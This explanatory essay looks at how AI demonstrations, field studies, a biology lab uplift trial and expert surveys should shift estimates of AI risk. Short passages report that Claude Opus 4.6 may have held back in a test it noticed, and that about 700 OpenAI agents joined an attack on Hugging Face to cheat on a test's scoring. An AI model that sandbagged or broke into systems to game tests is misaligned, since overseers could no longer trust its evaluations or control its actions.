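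The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality did not obviously suffer. This is somewhat reassuring, but people reverse only the mistakes they notice, and fewer of them were looking. The number of pull requests is also a doubtful measure of output when management has set a target for it, because developers can split the same work into more pieces, as Becker and colleagues had already pointed out.

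Two larger studies measured finished work as well as code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, agents that write code alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard examined more than 700 companies. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, lines of code rose by 30% after companies introduced agents, but the rate at which teams completed tasks and major features didn't change significantly. Submitted changes took 49% longer to reach the finished code, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often.

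The gains shrink at each step from writing code to releasing software, which fits the explanation that human review has become the bottleneck. The models can write the code, as the demonstrations showed, but a company's output does not necessarily grow in proportion. This matters for risk because many forecasts of sudden progress depend on AI speeding up AI research. An AI company faces similar bottlenecks, though METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that they have not stopped AI from speeding up research there considerably.

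### Tasks without an answer key

Programming is at least partly checkable, since code can be run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work that were harder to check, and graders scored the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The benchmarks therefore didn't reflect a large difference between the models, and they overstated how ready the models were for the job.

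A test with fixed answers would rarely catch these faults. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which complicates any plan to have models check each other. Still, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. A year earlier, the best agent in a test of freelance projects had produced acceptable work only 2.5% of the time, as Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. Fable's 82% on demanding research work would have been hard to predict from that result, although the two figures aren't comparable because 82% is an average grade and 2.5% is a pass rate.

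Research itself may be the most important case. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the central questions of two good AI papers that were still unpublished, so they couldn't copy the answers. The researchers who had written those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are very few, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. But they are also best placed to notice when a paper looks finished but contains no findings.

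Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, cite this experiment to support their claim of a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that most tests of progress towards that automation measure performance on easily verified tasks, where progress has been fastest.

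The Riemann proof and Epoch's results, which came out within days of each other, suggest a wide gap, but it is much less clear whether the gap is growing. To find out, researchers would have to give similar open-ended tasks to successive models and compare the trend with the one for verifiable tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations, but so far they have only early results.

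*Research acceleration* (2026), from the developer OpenAI, comes closest to showing a trend. It estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Software is usually easier to verify than a judgement about whether a training run is going well, so a simple division between verifiable and open-ended tasks doesn't explain these differences. OpenAI's figures include many failures, which makes them more informative than a list of successes would be.

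### Which cases come to light

These cases can't show what fraction of AI demonstrations mislead people, because critics don't choose demonstrations at random. They investigate those that seem too good to be true or come from famous companies, and write about them when they find something wrong. Suppose companies publish 200 demonstrations in a year and 20 are misleading. If critics investigate the 30 most suspicious and find 15 misleading ones, they miss five, and half of the audited demonstrations are misleading although the true rate is 10%.

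The same problem affects estimates of how quickly exaggerations are discovered. Olson and Bloom exposed exaggerations within days, but one that takes ten years to expose wouldn't be among the known cases yet. Understatement is even less likely to be discovered, because outsiders can examine a video or a leaderboard but not a model they have never heard of. METR needed Anthropic's permission for the access it had.

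The field studies' samples are unusual too. METR's first trial recruited experts working on code they knew extremely well, He and colleagues studied a single firm, and Epoch used its own research tasks. The results are better evidence about those settings than about AI in general.

To get a reliable rate, someone would have to list demonstrations before knowing how they turned out, pick some at random and audit every one picked. This would be far easier if companies kept adequate records. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that anyone who tests an AI system on a long real-world task state what the test is meant to measure, carry out practice runs, record every human intervention, release the logs and report the cost. Google's operating system announcement reported the cost but did not fully meet any of the other recommendations. In the project's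 first test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on the App Store. The researchers reported that a person had intervened once, which was avoidable, and that the agent had at one point lost track of where it kept some of its login details.

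## A biology benchmark, a laboratory trial and the risk forecasts around them

These audits compared AI systems with what people had said about them, but didn't measure whether the comparison changed anyone's estimate of risk. Researchers in biology have measured how such estimates change with new evidence about AI. In 2025, a group of experts estimated how much the risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise if AI did well on a virology test, which it did far sooner than they expected. A laboratory trial then found that AI helped beginners much less than one would expect from its test scores. A second group of forecasters estimated the risk before and after seeing the trial's results.

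### What the experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

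The institute also described thirteen capabilities that AI might gain and asked for conditional forecasts, which estimate the risk if a given event happens. If AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the forecast without that condition. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

SecureBio, a non-profit research group, designed this test to measure practical know-how. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting experiments, a skill that is hard to learn from a textbook. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

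The estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% are consistent only if the experts thought AI was unlikely to do this well so soon. By conservation of expected evidence, the chance they gave it had to be below 20%, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk would already account for the whole 0.3%, leaving no risk if AI did not do this well so soon. Medians don't have to obey this rule exactly, because a different person may be in the middle on each question, but most participants did expect AI to reach this level only after 2030.

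OpenAI's o3 matched the top team by April 2025, a few months after the experts gave their forecasts. The model also beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by the researcher Luca Righetti. An expert who meant the conditional forecast literally should then have put the risk at 1.5%.

The experts presumably took the test score as a sign that AI would help more people do dangerous laboratory work. Yet the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, slightly less than for the test score. A score is only indirect evidence of such an ability, so it should have raised the estimate by less. Some experts may have been thinking of the help that an AI that scored so well could give trained scientists, but it also seems likely that they gave the test too much weight.

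They were more hopeful about precautions. In the influenza case, their estimate of the risk fell back to 0.4% if companies kept their models' weights private and made their safeguards hard to get around, and if the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks using low-risk materials to do tasks that model the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, as well as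 the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and left them to work out which materials they needed. Those with AI had four hours of training in how to use it, and the models' safety filters were off. The scientists who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 17 virologists among them were the least accurate, with median predictions of 40% and 30%. The superforecasters came closest, with 16% and 8%, but they still expected AI to double the success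 rate.

The trial all but rules out what the median forecaster expected, but its small numbers make it weak evidence against a moderate benefit from AI. If everyone in the trial had a 6% chance of finishing, with or without AI, the result would be roughly 850,000 times more probable than if the forecasts of 27% and 12% had been correct, but only 2.6 times more probable than if AI had doubled the chance of finishing from 4% to 8%.

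Hong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the core task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that this benefit barely affected the main result because finishing required success at three difficult tasks. Few people managed that, so one or two lucky participants could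 change which group came out ahead.

The programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had helped them, although it had slowed them down. In the laboratory trial, beginners with access to AI became less confident between the second week and the eighth that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

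### How the forecasters revised their estimates

Parry and colleagues had also asked the 77 forecasters about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

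The change was small and in the direction that the slower-progress reading predicts. Most forecasters had been badly wrong about the trial, but fewer than half of them lowered their estimate of the risk. The estimate of the 15 who had predicted the trial best also fell, from 0.18% to 0.10%. The trial may not explain all of the change, because the forecasters also saw one another's answers and three months had passed.

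The episode is a poor test of the distorted-information reading, because nobody had misreported anything. The model o3 did match the top team. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer AI model's scores, describes the benchmark as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The trial changed how people interpreted an accurate score, so the forecasters had little reason to think worse of the people who report such scores.

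Righetti, who helped run the trial, considers it informative because it surprised so many people and nobody had known how well beginners would do without AI. But the forecasters said that even a very different result would change their estimates only moderately. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. That fivefold uplift would raise their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%.

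### Comparing the two surveys

These are the median estimates from both surveys:

| Who answered | What they supposed | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 46 experts | Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| 46 experts | AI matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| 46 experts | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 46 experts | The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |
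| Trial forecasters | Nothing in particular, before the trial's results | 0.3% |
| Trial forecasters | Nothing in particular, after the results | 0.2% |
| Trial forecasters | In a repeat, 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Trial forecasters | In a repeat, half of participants succeed | 1.3% |

The second survey began in August 2025 at the earliest, at least four months after o3 matched the top team. If the experts' conditional forecast had been a good guide, the new forecasters should have started near 1.5%. They started at 0.3%, the same figure the experts gave before anyone knew about o3.

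The comparison isn't exact, because the surveys had different participants and different questions. The second survey also counted outbreaks that killed fewer than 100,000 people if they caused $1 trillion in damage, but that should have raised the estimate. It also had a larger share of superforecasters, who might be less easily alarmed, but the superforecasters in the first survey largely agreed with the experts.

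Precautions may explain some of the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models could help people with little training make biological weapons. The experts had thought precautions could cancel most of the added risk, so a forecaster could believe the test score mattered and still forecast 0.3%. However, the experts also assumed a legal duty to screen DNA orders when they estimated 0.4%, and AI companies can't create that duty by themselves.

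People may also react more strongly to an imagined result than to a real one. Carlsmith worried about the opposite mistake, that people would stay calm about a powerful future system and then panic when they saw it. Someone asked to imagine AI matching a team of virologists may picture a world where AI has transformed biology, but when a model did match them, the world looked much as it had the month before. The experts' odd answers about influenza suggest that something like this happened, although only a repeat survey of the same people could confirm it.

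The two groups' forecasts were closer when the questions concerned more direct evidence. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus, and the trial forecasters put it at 1.3% if half of the participants in a repeat succeeded. The groups seem to have agreed on how practical ability among beginners would affect the risk. They differed over how much a test score shows about that ability, and the trial supports those who thought it showed less.

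Practical ability matters more in a separate model, from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The model covers only attacks by one person acting alone, and estimates a 0.1% yearly chance that such an attack causes an epidemic. That chance would rise to 0.6% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and made a significant difference in a study of how attackers operate. AI did not measurably increase the share of people who finished Active Site's tasks, even though those tasks were easier than making influenza.

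### What the trial says about newer models

The trial tested the models of mid-2025, and four new ones came out while it was running. Whether its result still holds in late 2026 depends on why AI helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire only through hands-on practice. Better models would then change little. The other is that the models gave bad advice, which better models can correct.

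In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as people with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The AI group mostly used models from the same generation as those in Active Site's trial. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two results and suggests that AI may help much more with analysis on a screen than with physical work. The computer-based study was less rigorous than the trial, since just ten people answered most of the written questions, but the difference is large.

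Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than beginners did with the models' help. Users in the laboratory had similar trouble using AI well. About 40% of them never showed it a picture of their work, though heavier users did no better. METR points out in its post that such trials measure a combination of what a model can do and how well people use it. People may get better at using AI even if the models stay the same.

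The evidence of bad advice comes from the trial's own records. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the participants' AI conversations and notebooks by researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND. They focused on one core task, which began with planning: participants had to choose the right materials and method. This step takes no manual skill, so AI should have been good at it.

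In the AI group, 12 people finished the task, and only 29 went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Success at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41%. The original analysis implied 21%, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle, because it counted 56 people as choosing the right materials. Many of the 56 had also ordered wrong materials and then used those.

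If better advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people who ordered materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished this task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group without AI. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite bad advice were probably better at the practical work too. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find more uplift.

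The forecasters didn't expect this result. After seeing it, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, which looks overconfident given that they had just been wrong by a factor of five. The experts in the first study had made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI, which mastered the virology test more than five years before most of them expected.

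Newer tests give a mixed picture. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs, gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in biology laboratories and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. These were based on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent would lose marks for a different but equally sensible choice. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Unlike an expert, a beginner usually can't supply such a hint.

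Anthropic has run trials that compare scores for the written plans people produce with and without its models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 in May 2025 and a later model multiplied them by 1.97, but the benefit dipped with Claude Opus 4.6. Recent models often notice when someone is testing them, so Claude Opus 4.6 might have held back during the trial, and the dip might not mean that it was less capable.

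Another laboratory trial is still needed. Active Site intends to repeat its study, and Righetti has proposed running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million. He thinks finding people who can organise a trial is a harder problem than the money, since the first took a team of four over a year. Even with two trials a year, results would usually describe models that developers had already replaced. The success rate of people without AI should stay useful for longer as a baseline for future trials.

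### An epidemic is not an existential catastrophe

All these estimates concern an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, about one in 80,000 worldwide, or does comparable damage. COVID-19 killed far more people without threatening humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, though a death toll at that threshold would still leave most of humanity alive.

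Converting a change in epidemic risk into a change in existential risk requires an estimate of how often an epidemic of this size would become an existential catastrophe, and neither survey collected one. If one in a thousand such epidemics did, the rise in annual epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5% would add 0.0012 percentage points a year to existential risk, or 0.012 points over a decade. By comparison, a single disappointing demonstration changed the total by two points in the earlier example about timelines.

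The laboratory result could still matter indirectly, as a reason to be more cautious about inferring from AI's test scores that it will soon give people dangerous practical abilities. But the trial tested beginners working by hand. An epidemic that threatened humanity's survival would more likely need experts to design something new, and an AI system that controlled laboratory equipment wouldn't depend on a beginner's hands. Righetti thinks trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define, but wants researchers to start piloting them now.

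## What surveys and forecasting panels show about updating

The biology forecasts covered only one route to disaster, but AI Impacts, the group Korzekwa worked for, has asked far more people about AI as a whole. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, using almost identical questions each time. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so comparing those surveys gives some idea of how researchers' timelines and risk estimates changed during an unusually well-publicised advance.

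### Earlier dates, much the same risk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports surveys of 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. Both asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave this a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 one. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for a 50% chance had moved by only one year.

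Estimates of the probability of disaster did not rise to match. Researchers assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of researchers who gave that outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

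AI Impacts also asked each person a more specific question, with the wording chosen at random. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% in both years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 mean of 16.2%. Another version specified that this outcome would come from humans failing to control AI, and its median was 10% in both years.

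These medians look inconsistent because failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability should not be higher. Grace (2022) suggested that the medians differed because different people answered the two versions of the question, and the median was close to the divide between those who said 5% and those who said 10%.

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved another five years earlier, to 2042, and that the median risk of extinction or disempowerment doubled to 10%. But the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, about 47% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more in 2023, and 51% did so in 2024. The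 median doubled because this small increase took the share past half, so the mean is a better guide to how much opinion changed.

### Why timelines and risk could come apart

None of the risk questions that AI Impacts asked in both 2022 and 2023 had a deadline. For the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, respondents also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so becoming more certain of its arrival gave them no reason to change their answer. A steady 5% is what we would expect if respondents think the technology is equally dangerous whenever it comes.

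In 2023 AI Impacts added a version that asked about the next hundred years. The answer to that version might not have moved much either, because 2047 and 2060 both fall well within a century. A question about disaster by 2050 would have been far more sensitive to the difference between those dates.

Although researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, their views on how quickly AI would improve after that had also barely changed. In all three surveys up to 2023, the median researcher saw a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

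AI researchers also disagreed about whether slower progress would be better. In 2023, AI Impacts asked them what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-nine per cent chose a faster pace and 35% a slower one. By the end of 2024, the two were tied at 34%, although support for "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9%. These answers don't refute the view that slower progress reduces risk, because a researcher who values the benefits of AI can accept that a faster pace adds to the risk and still prefer it. But they show that many people in the field don't consider a delay good news overall.

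### How far to trust the shift in dates

The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked half of the researchers for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for the event's probability by a given year. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the widely reported 13-year shift.

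The wording affects the answers even more when the question is about jobs. Researchers put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116, almost seventy years later than the date they gave for every task. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap.

The change between surveys is more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings each time. Even the more cautious half of respondents in 2023 estimated 34 years, less than the 37 years from all respondents combined in 2022. The estimated date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

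Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. One task that moved earlier was playing StarCraft at the top level from video of the screen. Researchers seem to have revised their general sense of how fast AI was advancing more than their view of what any one task required.

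### Who answers, and what they have been asked to imagine

People who already worry about AI might be more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions against this. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents were paid so that people without a special interest would reply. About 15% of those invited took part in 2023, a normal rate for a survey of this size. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts can't be responsible for that figure.

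This is a good answer to the charge of a biased sample, but it doesn't address the survey's framing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's objection that this framing promotes the existential-risk view. People who have never thought about human extinction are probably more open to such influence than people with settled opinions. Still, framing that stays the same can't easily explain a change from one year to the next.

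The sample may be skewed in other ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so the survey probably underrepresents them more than it used to. These researchers are the most likely to have used unreleased models.

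### What changed people's minds

ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably contributed a lot to the 13-year shift, but in the same period, prominent researchers signed two public letters about AI safety and governments began discussing regulation. The survey answers would look the same whether a researcher shortened their timelines after trying ChatGPT or after noticing that respected colleagues had become alarmed.

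AI Impacts also recruits a new sample for each survey, so its results show how opinion changed across the field but not how any one person updated. If half of all researchers raised their estimate of existential risk from 5% to 8% because AGI looked closer, and the other half lowered theirs from 5% to 2% because governments had noticed the problem, the average would stay at 5% even though every researcher had updated.

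To isolate the effect of a demonstration, researchers would have to question the same people twice and show the demonstration to a randomly chosen half of them in between. The biology forecasters answered twice, but all of them learned the trial's result before answering again, so there was no comparison group.

In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) followed 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked the reasons for their views. They brought the two groups together in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, while the concerned participants were all experts. Staff of the study's funder and others in the effective altruism community, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, had referred the concerned participants.

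The participants read, argued and made forecasts over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year. Unlike AI Impacts, they did not count futures in which humanity survived in comfort but had lost control.

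The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their estimates remained so far apart.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. For these three, an impressive demonstration lowered the estimate of existential risk by informing society. This is the mechanism behind the distorted-information reading, working in the opposite direction. Three people is a very small sample, and people can be wrong about why they changed their minds, but these cases show that the same release can shorten timelines and still reduce someone's estimate of the risk.

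### Why most milestones would not settle the argument

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts on the larger question. They preferred ones that would be answered by 2030. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, though often debated, turned out to be weak cruxes.

The groups' forecasts help explain this. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

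When a concerned person and a sceptic agree on how likely a milestone is, they usually can't expect its outcome to bring their risk estimates closer together. Suppose the concerned person puts the risk at 20%, the sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give the milestone a 50% chance. If AI reaches it, their estimates will rise to 30% and 1.5%. If not, they will fall to 10% and 0.5%. The gap will be either 28.5 or 9.5 percentage points, which averages to 19, the same as today. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to two people. Each may learn a lot, but they can expect to end up closer only if they disagree about how likely the milestone is, or if one estimate might overtake the other.

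Such a disagreement isn't enough, however. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. Claude has now solved one by proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proof should have surprised the second group much more, but it will change their estimates of existential risk only if they think mathematical ability is related to whether AI gets out of control. Christiano thinks it is, because he worries that machine learning research will go the way mathematics has. Someone who doubts that AI will ever want to escape may be amazed by the proof without becoming more afraid.

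The best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Many sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them. The concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without such a finding. Even so, for the median pair of participants, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

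METR has since investigated something similar. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how a test was scored and how to cheat on it. That is closer to what the sceptics wanted to see than any benchmark result. But breaking into a company to cheat on a test isn't the same as an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown, so a sceptic could reasonably say the crux is still open.

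Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. This also means that a demonstration could persuade a few trusted people first and others later, much as Grace expected in her reply to Yudkowsky about fire alarms.

### Putting a value on a question

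Forecasters can calculate how useful a question is before they know the answer. A standard method starts by measuring a person's uncertainty about the final outcome:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is their probability of an existential catastrophe. The uncertainty, H, is measured in bits. It is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the person is certain either way. The value of a question is the amount by which they expect its answer to reduce H:

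Value = H(p) − [P(yes) × H(p if yes) + P(no) × H(p if no)]

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned person puts the risk at 25%. They see a 20% chance of good news, perhaps a breakthrough in alignment, that would cut their estimate to 6.2%. Without it, their estimate would rise to 29.7%. Their uncertainty today is 0.81 bits. It would be 0.34 bits after the good news and 0.88 bits otherwise, which gives a weighted average of 0.77. Learning whether the good news arrives would therefore reduce their uncertainty by about 0.04 bits on average. That is about 5% of the 0.81 bits they would gain from learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

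The matching example for a sceptic starts from an estimate of 1%. A development with a 20% chance would raise it to 3.37%, while its absence would lower it to 0.41%. This question is over 9% as informative as the oracle would be, which makes it more informative for the sceptic than the other question is for the concerned person. Yet the development would raise the sceptic's estimate by only about 2.4 points, so news can be very informative to a sceptic and still leave them far below somebody at 25%.

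At least half of the participants in each group had a question worth 5% to 10% as much as the oracle or more, but the questions were rarely the same across groups. The best ones for the concerned group tended to be about alignment, and the best ones for the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Announcements of new model capabilities usually don't cover any of these topics.

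The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran this project, also searched more systematically for good questions in a study called Conditional Trees. Interviews, mainly with 21 experts, produced 75 questions about developments that would change the experts' views on AI risk. A conditional tree arranges such questions in branches, so that each forecast depends on the answers before it. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction under different answers, and the institute used their estimates to put a value on the questions. The values therefore show what would persuade eight careful generalists, and may be a poor guide to what would persuade an AI researcher or a government.

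### Risk under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's ninth survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and tested the slower-progress reading more directly than the AI Impacts surveys had. Participants estimated the risk of a catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

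A catastrophe here means that AI directly causes more than 10% of the world's population to die within five years. The median expert gave these estimates:

| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures can be used to estimate how much a demonstration should change someone's estimate of the risk. If an impressive result leads a person to move 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, the experts' estimates imply that the person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 should rise by 1.6 points. If the result proves hollow and the person moves the 20 points back, the estimate should fall by the same amount. In the earlier example about timelines, which used invented figures, a 20-point shift changed the risk by two points.

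Someone who only wants to know what a piece of news implies can use these numbers without knowing whether rapid progress would itself cause the extra deaths. A world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition or weaker regulation, and the experts' estimates would include the effects of both. A government deciding whether to slow AI down does need to know the cause, because slowing progress might leave those other dangers in place. Many of the experts did see a causal link. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

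The panel also considered much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Participants most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A single transport accident can kill 50 people, so this forecast is compatible with a low estimate of existential risk.

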